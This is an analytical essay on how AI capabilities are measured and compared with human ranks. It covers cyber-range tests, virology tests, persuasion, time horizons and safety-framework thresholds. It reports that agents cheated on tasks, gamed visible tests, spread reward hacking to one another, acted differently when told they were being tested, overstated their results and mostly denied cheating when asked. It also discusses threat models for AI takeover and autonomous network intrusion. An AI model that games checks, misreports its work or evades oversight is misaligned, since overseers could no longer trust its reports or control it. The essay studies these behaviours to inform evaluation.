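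The clearest recent result comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the British government. In April 2026 a model completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network for the first time. AISI then built harder tests. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports on the hardest, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the test took five months to design, build and secure.

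| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | all 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | all 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

No human helped the models during these runs. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, so we can be 95% confident that its true success rate under the same conditions is at least 78%.

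OpenAI's usual safeguards against cyber misuse were off during the tests, so the results don't describe what a member of the public could do with the released model. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists further limits. The network had automated protection, but no person or AI was watching for intruders and responding to them. The testers had disabled one set of security features for technical reasons, and the software lacked recent security updates. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

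The network was also small and had no cloud services, real users or outdated systems. It's unclear whether this made the test easier or harder than a real attack, since old and forgotten systems are often the weakest part of a company's network. AISI also thinks better software around the models, larger budgets or human guidance could improve the results.

This result is criterion-referenced, so it can be understood without knowing how many people could do the same. OpenAI's definition of a "Critical" cyber capability, which AISI says the results support, also refers to what a model can do, not to a human rank. A rank would also hide most of the progress between the last two models. Both always succeeded, but the newer one took about a third of the time and cost 60% less. A thousand runs at the newer model's median cost would come to $168,000, perhaps no more than a company would pay one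 or two skilled security testers for a year.

A human rank is most informative in biology, because researchers there have recruited the right norm group. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros et al., 2025) presents 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists, who could search the internet, averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their specialties. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model that newer ones have long since overtaken, scored 43.8% and outperformed 94% of the experts.

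The choice of norm group again changes how impressive this sounds. If there is one such expert for every 100,000 people, and nobody outside the field would do better, the top 6% of experts are the top one in 1.7 million of everyone. But the comparison with experts is more useful to someone worried about biological weapons, because a would-be attacker would need an expert's help. Still, a written test doesn't measure whether a model can get an inexperienced person to do the months of careful manual work that virology also requires.

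Persuasion has no natural norm group of this kind, and nobody has measured how well a representative sample of adults persuades others. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 people, in which 19 language models argued for positions on 707 political issues. Additional training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions about how to argue made them up to 27% more so. Model size and tailoring arguments to the individual made less difference.

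These results suggest that a model's rank in general ability may be a poor guide to how persuasive it is. If special training matters more than size, a fairly weak model could be more persuasive than a much stronger one. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate, so the same training could raise a model's rank in persuasion and lower its rank in accuracy.

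The danger also depends on the number of conversations, not just the effect of each one. Suppose a political canvasser talks to 20 people a day and changes the minds of one in ten, while a model holds a million conversations a day and changes the minds of one in 20. The model is half as persuasive and would rank well below the canvasser on a test of persuasion, but it would change 50,000 minds a day compared with the canvasser's two.

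An AI system that could do AI research alone might speed up the development of its successors. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one recently published by human researchers that was new to the models. The best attempt, by GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and the models' reports overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but the human method was not new to them.

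The 15% does not show that the models would rank low among humans, because the human method came from a published paper, and researchers mostly publish the ideas that worked. Many competent researchers with the same budget would probably also have invented nothing as good. To find the models' percentile, Epoch AI would have to give the same task to a sample of AI researchers, including those who would fail. The result is also a weak guide to how the models would do on other research problems, because it compares them with only one human method.

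The result does show that a rank on familiar tasks might be a poor guide to the ability to invent something. Owen and Bye point out that models can already do much of the software engineering in AI research. A ranking based on that work alone would place them far higher than this experiment does.

### Harms that need several abilities

Many plans fail because of one step. Suppose a plan has six steps that each require a different ability, and a system succeeds at five of them 90% of the time but at the sixth only 10% of the time. If success at each step is independent, the chance of completing the plan is

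0.9⁵ × 0.1 = 5.9%

Suppose a dangerous task requires six abilities, and an AI succeeds 90% of the time at five of them and 10% of the time at the sixth. If these successes are independent, the AI completes the task 5.9% of the time. Raising the five strong abilities to 99% increases this to 9.5%, while raising only the weak one to 90% increases it to 53%. The average of the six success rates rises by 7.5 points in the first case and 13 in the second, so an average ability score would show only a moderate difference between the two changes, even though the second adds much more risk.

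Some people use a similar argument to conclude that an AI takeover is very unlikely. To gain control of the world, they say, a system would have to be close to the best in every relevant field, which might include strategy, hacking, persuasion, science, engineering and finance. Abilities correlate in people, but it would still be extraordinary to find one person who outperforms 99.9% of the workers in all of them. AI systems may share a basic design, as people share a biology, but the best system in each field will still be a specialist. A single system that was better than nearly all people and all other AI systems in every field would therefore be just as extraordinary.

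The human half of this argument partly depends on how long people take to learn things. If six abilities were unrelated, only one person in 10¹⁸ would be in the top 0.1% of the population at all six. If every pair correlates at 0.5, as mental tests roughly do, and the normal curve holds that far out, about one person in two million would be, or around 4,000 people alive today. People who outperform 99.9% of the *professionals* in six fields are far rarer, mainly because each profession takes years to learn. A language model learns about all six in the same training run, so the lack of such people is weaker evidence about AI than it seems.

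One reply to the argument is that AI abilities rise together. GPT-4 was better than GPT-3 at almost everything, whereas an adult usually gets better at only one or a few things in a year. The sceptics answer that the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was more like growing from 10 to 20 years old, because children also improve at everything before they specialise as adults.

The correlations between benchmark scores only partly support the reply. They make it likely that the next model will be better at most of the six abilities, but not that it will be good at all six, because all models could have the same weakness.

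How dangerous a system is also depends on whom it has to beat. The sceptics think that a takeover depends mostly on how capable a system is relative to other people and AI systems, so they worry less about rising capabilities than about one group having far more than everyone else. A system that outperforms every human might achieve little if thousands of equally capable systems protect the networks and institutions it would need to control. This seems right, and it means that a rank among unaided people compares the system with the wrong opponents. But it assumes that the other systems would help the defenders, which depends on how they behave, not on how capable they are.

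The strongest objection to the argument is that a system may not need every ability itself. Rulers have taken over countries without being good at flying aircraft or repairing tanks, because other people did those things for them. An AI system that can't do laboratory work could pay someone who can, or work for people who want the same result. Specialised systems could also divide the work, as companies do. Even if no single system is the best at everything, as the sceptics say, that would not then make a takeover very unlikely.

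Tools can also fill gaps in a model's abilities. Booz Allen, an American consulting firm, tested how well 18 models could break into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the gap between Mythos and the others closed when the testers added a cheap harness, the software through which a model works. A company or regulator that had concluded from the original ranking that the other 17 models were safe would have had to revise that conclusion, even though no model had changed.

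Not every weakness is easy to repair. Hiring people takes money and carries a risk that they will tell others, and a system that can't plan for months may also be bad at managing people who can. But because outside help can make up for some weaknesses, a model's lowest score is a poor measure of safety unless the testers have also tried giving the model whatever help it could realistically get.

### Ability and propensity

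A system's *propensity* is what it tends to do, rather than what it can do. People who hear that someone is an expert surgeon usually assume that the surgeon also tries to help patients. This is reasonable because surgeons go through years of supervised training and can lose their licence or go to prison. These reasons don't follow from a surgeon's exam rank, and they don't apply to a model with the same rank.

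Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from a startup that tests the safety of AI models, includes a measure of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. It gives the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. The next table compares some of these rates, two of them from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), with the models' accuracy on a single try at Humanity's First Exam:

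| Model | Accuracy on a single try | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 8.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 4.1% |

Gemini 4 Neon is one point less accurate than GPT-6.2 Astra but cheats ten times as often. It cheats about twice as often as the two Claude models, which are less accurate. Two models in the tracker cheated in more than half of their runs: Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%).

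The pattern is similar on a broader measure of ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra top the index, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), but their cheating rates differ by a factor of five.

Even a low rate of cheating matters when people run many copies of an agent. An agent that cheats in 0.8% of runs has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 runs. In 1,000 runs, it would cheat about eight times, compared with about 80 times at a rate of 8%. A company that checks one run in ten might catch most kinds of cheating at the higher rate but miss some kinds entirely at the lower one.

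These rates can change greatly with the model's situation. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents running on six leading models. When the agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. On a new problem where no teammate's work was visible, the cheating rate was still 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% among those that had seen an empty record.

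In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Testing agents one at a time would therefore greatly underestimate how often they cheat in large groups, where their speed and numbers make them most useful.

Models may also behave differently when they know someone is testing them. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave Claude models a task they could complete by taking a forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs, but in 7% when peralice added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line made little difference for its predecessor, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). This was a quick study of a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds more generally, a low cheating rate could mean either that a model rarely cheats or that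 it recognised the test.

Different tests can also give different answers about which model behaves better. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 have the same rate in Gray Swan's scenarios, but on a benchmark that peralice helped to build, Fable cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus in about 30%. Propensity tests thus share some of the problems of ability tests, since the result depends on which situations the testers include. In July 2026 AISI tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*), and most didn't admit it when asked.

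Researchers could, in principle, rank propensities among people. They could put a few hundred employees in Gray Swan's scenarios, count how often each one cheats, and report that a model is more honest than 80% of them. This rank might be informative, but they would have to report it separately from the rank in ability. Averaging the two would let greater ability offset lower honesty, even though a dishonest system is generally more dangerous if it is also very capable.

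### Which experts an attacker could do without

The best argument for using human ranks in safety work is that they indicate what kind of expert an attacker no longer needs. Morris and colleagues recommend expert baselines for this sort of question, such as comparing a model with expert programmers when considering cybersecurity.

A rough calculation shows why this matters. Suppose one person in 100,000 has the skill to cause some catastrophe, one in 100,000 wants to, and the two are unrelated. The expected number of people with both is

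8.3 billion × 1/100,000 × 1/100,000 = 0.83

If a model gave the skill to everyone, the number would rise to 83,000. The rank of the skill is what determines how much protection its rarity used to provide, so "as able as the top 100,000th human" would for once be a useful thing to know. (The true starting number could be higher or lower than 0.83, since someone who wants to cause harm might study for years to be able to, while most people who become experts have other plans for their lives.)

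But the calculation assumes that having access to a model is as good as having the skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of biology tasks, some with language models and some with only the internet. Of those with models, 5.2% completed the core series, compared with 6.6% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group with models did better on most individual tasks, though not by a statistically significant margin. The models dated from around the time when o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on the written test. Newer models may be better at teaching, but at that time a model's very high rank among experts didn't mean that a novice could use it to replace an expert.

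Safeguards also limit how much of a model's ability an attacker can use, and a human rank doesn't measure them. Gray Swan estimates that a single attempt to get help with biological weapons has a 2.9% chance of succeeding with GPT-6.2 Astra and a 6.2% chance with Gemini 4 Neon. Two models with the same rank in biology could therefore give attackers quite different amounts of help, and a model with no safeguards could be more dangerous than a more capable model that has them.

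The idea of replacing an expert doesn't fit some cases well. In AISI's network test, the models worked alone from start to finish, and AISI did not measure how much they could help a human attacker. Someone with no knowledge of computers could perhaps have started those runs, in which case the models would have replaced a whole team rather than just one kind of expert.

Even a model with a low rank could be dangerous. Few criminals can recruit even a mediocre virologist or hacker, and fewer still can find one who will work all night, unpaid, without going to the police. A model at the 30th percentile of experts could therefore be much better than the help they have now.

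## Scales that could replace a single human rank

Several existing scales avoid a single human rank. Romero and colleagues give each ability its own scale. A *time horizon* measures the tasks a model can do by how long they take people. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, describes levels of AI ability in words. AI companies set thresholds in their safety frameworks.

| Scale | Norm group | Same meaning for people and machines? | Works above the best human? | Covers dangerous abilities? |
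|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated scales | Everyone alive, estimated by language models | Mostly untested | Only if someone extends the rubrics | Not directly |
| Time horizon | Skilled contractors | Only roughly | Only while people can finish the tasks | Hacking and AI research |
| OECD levels | None | Doubtful | Not consistently | Hardly any |
| Safety thresholds | Varies, from novices to whole research teams | Usually doesn't matter | Yes | Yes, those the company lists |

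(The Epoch Capabilities Index does badly on the second question, because people's place on it depends on which tests they took, and the jaggedness index does badly on the third, because it caps every lead at three standard deviations.)

### A calibrated scale for each ability

Romero and colleagues start from ADeLe, a set of rubrics that Zhou and colleagues published in 2025. The rubrics describe 18 demands a question can make on whoever answers it. These demands include logical reasoning, verbal comprehension, knowledge of the natural sciences, knowing the limits of one's own knowledge, and modelling other people's minds. Another, "volume", grows with the logarithm of the time a competent person needs to answer.

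A language model rates every demand of each question from 0 to 5 or more, using the question and its scoring rules but not anyone's answers. A question about a long contract might get a 4 for volume and a 1 for quantitative reasoning.

These ratings are criterion-referenced. To connect them to people, Romero and colleagues convert p, the share of the world's population that would answer a question correctly, into a level:

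L = −log_B(p)

The share of people who succeed shrinks by a factor of B, the base, from one level to the next. With a base of 10, one person in 100 succeeds at level 2 and one in 100,000 at level 5.

Nobody knows p for the whole world, so the researchers asked language models to estimate it from existing test results. In one question from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, students use a formula relating a man's steps per minute to his pace length to work out how fast he walks. In the PISA sample, 19% got it right. The researchers described the sample to the models and asked what percentage of people worldwide would succeed, given differences in age, schooling, health and how much people forget after leaving school.

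To check such estimates, the researchers gave five models the results of one subgroup, such as pupils from one country, and asked them to estimate the success rate in the full sample, which was already known.

| Test | Average error of the models' estimates | Average error if the subgroup's rate is left unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| ICAR (reasoning puzzles) | 0.03–0.04 | 0.068 |
| TIMSS (school maths and science) | 0.12–0.16 | 0.129 |

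An error of 0.03 is three percentage points. On ICAR, the models' adjustments removed roughly half of the error. On TIMSS, three of the five models were less accurate than simply assuming that the full sample would do as well as the subgroup. The models' estimates also preserved the order of the questions less well than the unadjusted subgroup rates did, correlating with the true rates at 0.53 to 0.71, compared with 0.83 for the unadjusted rates.

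The TIMSS estimates were much better for some countries than for others. The correlation was about 0.59 in a group of mostly Western and English-speaking countries, but 0.02 in a group that included Singapore, Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. This unevenness is a serious weakness in a scale for the whole world, since most people don't live in Western countries. Romero and colleagues suggest that calibrating for each culture could help.

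The check also covers only estimates from part of a sample to the full sample, and leaves out the most important step, from the full sample to humanity. That step requires the same kind of estimate, but with no known answer to compare it with. The full samples are unusual too. The main ICAR sample had an average age of 26, and about three quarters of its members lived in the United States. Extreme levels are even harder to estimate. PISA tested somewhat more than 400,000 students, so a question at level 5 would have had about four solvers even if every student had tried it.

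Romero and colleagues then tested whether one step up the rubric is equally steep for every ability. For each, they took the questions on which that demand was the highest, plotted the estimated human difficulty against the rubric level, and fitted a straight line. The slope gives the base:

| Ability | Fitted base | How many times fewer people succeed at level 5 than at level 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 32 | about 1,000,000 |
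| Attention | 17 | about 87,000 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | about 670 |
| Quantitative and logical reasoning | 1.7 | 9 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | 2.5 |

If the original rubrics had worked as intended, every base would be about 10. Because the bases differ, a model at level 4 in both volume and spatial reasoning has reached a level that far fewer people reach on volume. The calibration is supposed to correct this, but a low base can also result from the choice of questions. The researchers excluded all questions that need a picture, so their spatial questions may have been a poor sample of what makes spatial problems hard.

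On the scale for modelling other minds, questions with a higher rating tended to be easier for people, when they should have been harder. Romero and colleagues think this happened because they had too few examples at levels 3 and 4, which is plausible. The scale is unusable until someone collects more, and it is probably the most relevant of the 18 to manipulation.

The norm group is also odd because it includes babies and people with dementia. The researchers acknowledge that this could make "human level" easier for AI to reach than a comparison with healthy, educated adults would. They reply that the choice doesn't matter much once the units are fixed, just as it doesn't matter today how people first chose the length of the metre. Anyone can then measure students, surgeons or AI systems in the same units. This is a good answer about the units, but it doesn't help a reader who hears only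 that a model is "above human level".

Fixing the units for people doesn't establish measurement invariance either. Romero and colleagues argue that the errors of people and AI systems correlate if the measure of difficulty is good enough, but the direct comparisons of question difficulty described earlier gave mixed results. With a base of 10, the best person alive at something is at level 9.9, and the formula can't assign a higher level because p would be zero. The rubrics could describe higher levels, since someone can describe a task that no person has ever done.

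### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The measure is based on how long a task takes people who can do it, regardless of how many people can.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to complete software tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The AI model then attempts each task six times. Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time:

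chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^a)

Here t is how long the task takes people, and a sets how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The horizon h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Recent models succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a fifth as long as h, which makes a about 0.86. A model with a ten-hour horizon would then succeed at 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 50-hour tasks.

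| Model | Added to METR's results | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 hours 53 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Best public models | November 2026 | up to 27 hours |

The last row uses a different set of tasks, because METR warned in May 2026 that its existing tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added harder tasks and found that horizons now double about every 3.6 months. Estimates for individual models are much less certain than this trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's horizon.

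A time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how many people can do them, though it is sometimes read as a rank. Preparing a company's accounts might take a week and finding a gap in a difficult proof an afternoon, yet far more people could do the accounts. Some tasks also have no sensible human time. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis asks how long an average physicist would have needed to discover general relativity in 1915, and perhaps no amount of time would have been enough.

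The norm group for a horizon is the people METR timed. They average about five years of relevant experience, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. But they had never seen the projects before, so METR compares them with new hires or freelancers. On maintenance tasks from METR's own code, its engineers were about ten times as fast as the contractors. If METR had timed only people who knew the code, both the task lengths and the models' horizons would be much shorter.

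*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates how much such choices matter. If the human times were all wrong by as much as people typically differ from each other, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon could then be about 5 hours or about 28. Accounting for people's failed attempts raises horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that multiplies all horizons by the same number doesn't change how fast they grow. But if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, the error would grow with task length, and ErnestScribbler couldn't test for that without more data.

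The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Increasing an AI system's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

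The fitted curve can also produce a shorter horizon when a model succeeds at more tasks. Changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes in the data lowers its horizon by about 25%, because the extra successes make the curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

Lewis doubts that horizons measure amounts of ability. Opus 4.6's horizon is more than twice that of Opus 4.5, so if each hour represented the same amount of ability, one update would have added more than the entire previous history of AI. He thinks it more likely that the time people need rises exponentially as tasks get harder for them. Steady progress by AI would then look exponential in hours. METR's data fit this idea fairly well, since each additional 6% of tasks solved corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon.

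One could also measure time horizons for people. According to Lewis, METR's contractors have a horizon of about an hour and a half on the same tasks. He warns against concluding that a model with ten times that horizon is ten times as good an engineer. One could compare the model with each contractor, but that requires each person's results, which a single horizon doesn't contain.

The time horizon is useful for the dangerous abilities that METR's tasks cover. These tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and none tests laboratory work or persuasion. Most have answers that a computer can check, but the November update also included tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of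 them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A horizon of 27 hours on checkable tasks doesn't extend to work that requires judgment.

### Levels described in words

For the OECD's AI Capability Indicators, experts described five levels of capability in each of nine domains, including language, social interaction, problem solving and robotics, so the scale needs no human scores. In language, a level 1 system matches keywords, like a simple search engine. A level 3 system reliably understands and produces correct meanings, and a level 5 system keeps learning and can pick up any language from a small amount of data. In social interaction, attracting a waiter's attention is an example of a level 4 task.

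A reader learns much more about what a system can do from a description like this than from "90th percentile". But each level combines several abilities, so an uneven system may fit parts of different levels. The OECD puts both ChatGPT 4o and AIBO, Sony's robot dog, at level 2 in social interaction. ChatGPT 4o has a good social memory but no body, while AIBO has a body but is worse at solving social problems. In problem solving, the experts found that language models could handle everyday wording, a level 3 ability, but the kinds of problem they could handle were closer to level 1. These ratings describe old models, but newer uneven models would be hard to place for the same reason.

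The levels also don't form a scale that continues smoothly above people. Some planning programs are superhuman at logistics but are at level 2 because they work only on well-defined problems, so getting better at logistics wouldn't move them up. But level 5 in social interaction requires an unlimited social memory and success in any social environment, which is more than any person has, so even a well-liked diplomat would arguably be at level 4.

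The experts reintroduced human comparisons when they chose the levels. The social scale treats long-term, in-person interaction between people as the complete form of social ability. A system that could persuade millions by text might therefore get a modest rating. Persuasion appears at the top of the problem-solving scale, but only as one item in a list that also includes resolving conflicts and detecting bullying.

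### Thresholds in safety frameworks

Safety frameworks are documents in which AI companies set out precautions for models that reach certain thresholds. Most thresholds describe what a model could do or what it would enable someone to do.

In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if it gives novices with some technical background meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools they could have used in 2021. For AI research, "High" means that the model is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework has a threshold for a model that can fully automate, at about the same cost, the work of any Google team trying to improve AI.

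These criteria all still contain a human comparison. "Mid-career engineer" is about as vague as the "skilled adults" in Google DeepMind's levels of AGI. But the comparison is more useful than a percentile among all adults because it specifies the people whose absence currently limits what a company or an attacker can do. The Google DeepMind threshold also takes cost into account, which no human rank does.

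Anthropic uses its own past as the comparison. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a threshold in the July 2026 version of the company's policy. Anthropic reaches the threshold if AI capabilities are improving, or it expects them to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. AI automation must also be a plausible cause of the speed-up.

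This threshold concerns a dangerous speed-up, whether it comes from one brilliant model or thousands of mediocre copies. A human rank would not measure that speed-up. The threshold also doesn't require a test that is equally fair to people and machines.

METR investigated Anthropic's progress using an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and found that progress was about twice as fast from October 2025 to October 2026 as in the year before. That comparison requires an interval scale, one with equal units. Lewis's objection to such indices applies here, because steady progress can look like acceleration if newer benchmarks are more sensitive to small improvements than older ones.

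METR had other evidence too, but the public version of its report redacts most of what the investigators found most informative, so outsiders can't check whether that evidence avoids the problem of unequal units. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't part of this investigation, concludes from the public version that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic said in November that it might do so imminently.

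Cotra also translates the doubling back into human terms. Capabilities depend on computing power and algorithms, so if computing power grows no faster than before, doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally, the researchers' work has to speed up by the square of that number, or four to nine times. Because the easiest ideas are found first, she raises the estimate to perhaps ten times. The result is very uncertain, but it shows that even a threshold for a whole company can be expressed in terms of how much people get done.

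Thresholds also show only whether a model is above or below them. Two models below a threshold may be very different distances from it, so a company that wants warning before a model crosses it still needs a finer measurement, such as a success rate or a time horizon.

### Rewriting "the top 100,000th human"

None of these scales replaces a general rank with an equally general number that works. They do suggest what a more modest claim should contain. Suppose someone says that a model is "as able as the top 100,000th human" and, when asked, explains that they were thinking of programming. An invented test shows how to turn this into something people can check:

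| Part of the claim | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Task | None | Fix 20 bugs that users of open-source programs reported after the model's training ended |
| Success | None | The program's maintainers accept the fix without knowing who wrote it |
| Norm group | Everyone, presumably | 40 professional programmers, picked at random from a large professional register |
| Conditions | None | Two hours per bug, internet access, no AI help for the people, and payment for each accepted fix |
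| Consistency | None | Five separate attempts at each bug by the model |
| Date | None | November 2026, with the exact version of the model |

Suppose the model fixes 15 of the 20 bugs on its first attempt, and 34 of the 40 programmers fix fewer than 15. The claim becomes:

*In November 2026, this version of the model fixed 15 of 20 newly reported bugs on its first attempt, more than 34 of 40 professional programmers did in the same time without AI help. It fixed 11 of the bugs in all five attempts.*

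Very different models can have the same success rate. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which, on tasks near its time horizon, always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. An employer could safely give it the first group if someone could identify those tasks in advance. If a model instead succeeded half the time on every task, someone would have to check all its work.

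The model's percentile rank is 85, but that is based on only 40 programmers, so its rank among all programmers on the register could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 94. The choice of the 20 bugs adds more uncertainty.

The top 15% of programmers is far from the top one in 100,000 people, though perhaps not as far as it looks. If one person in 300 is a professional programmer, the register represents them all, and nobody else would outscore the model, then a model in the top 15% of programmers is in the top one in 2,000 people. It would have to be in the top one in 333 programmers to be in the top one in 100,000 people. The testers could be 95% confident that it had reached that rank if it outscored all of 1,000 randomly chosen programmers. Testing them would take 1,000 working weeks, which is expensive but possible. The same test with people chosen at random from the whole world would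 need about 300,000 participants, nearly all of whom would fix no bugs.

A company deciding whether to use the model may not need a norm group. Hong reports that Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work and judged the results by the standard it expects of employees. None met it, including the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Such a company can check and use a claim like "meets our standard on 12 of our 20 tasks" regardless of how rare the ability is among people.

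The full claim about programming is too long for a headline, but "Better than about 85% of professional programmers at fixing new bugs, as of November 2026" would fit and still includes the task, the norm group and the date.
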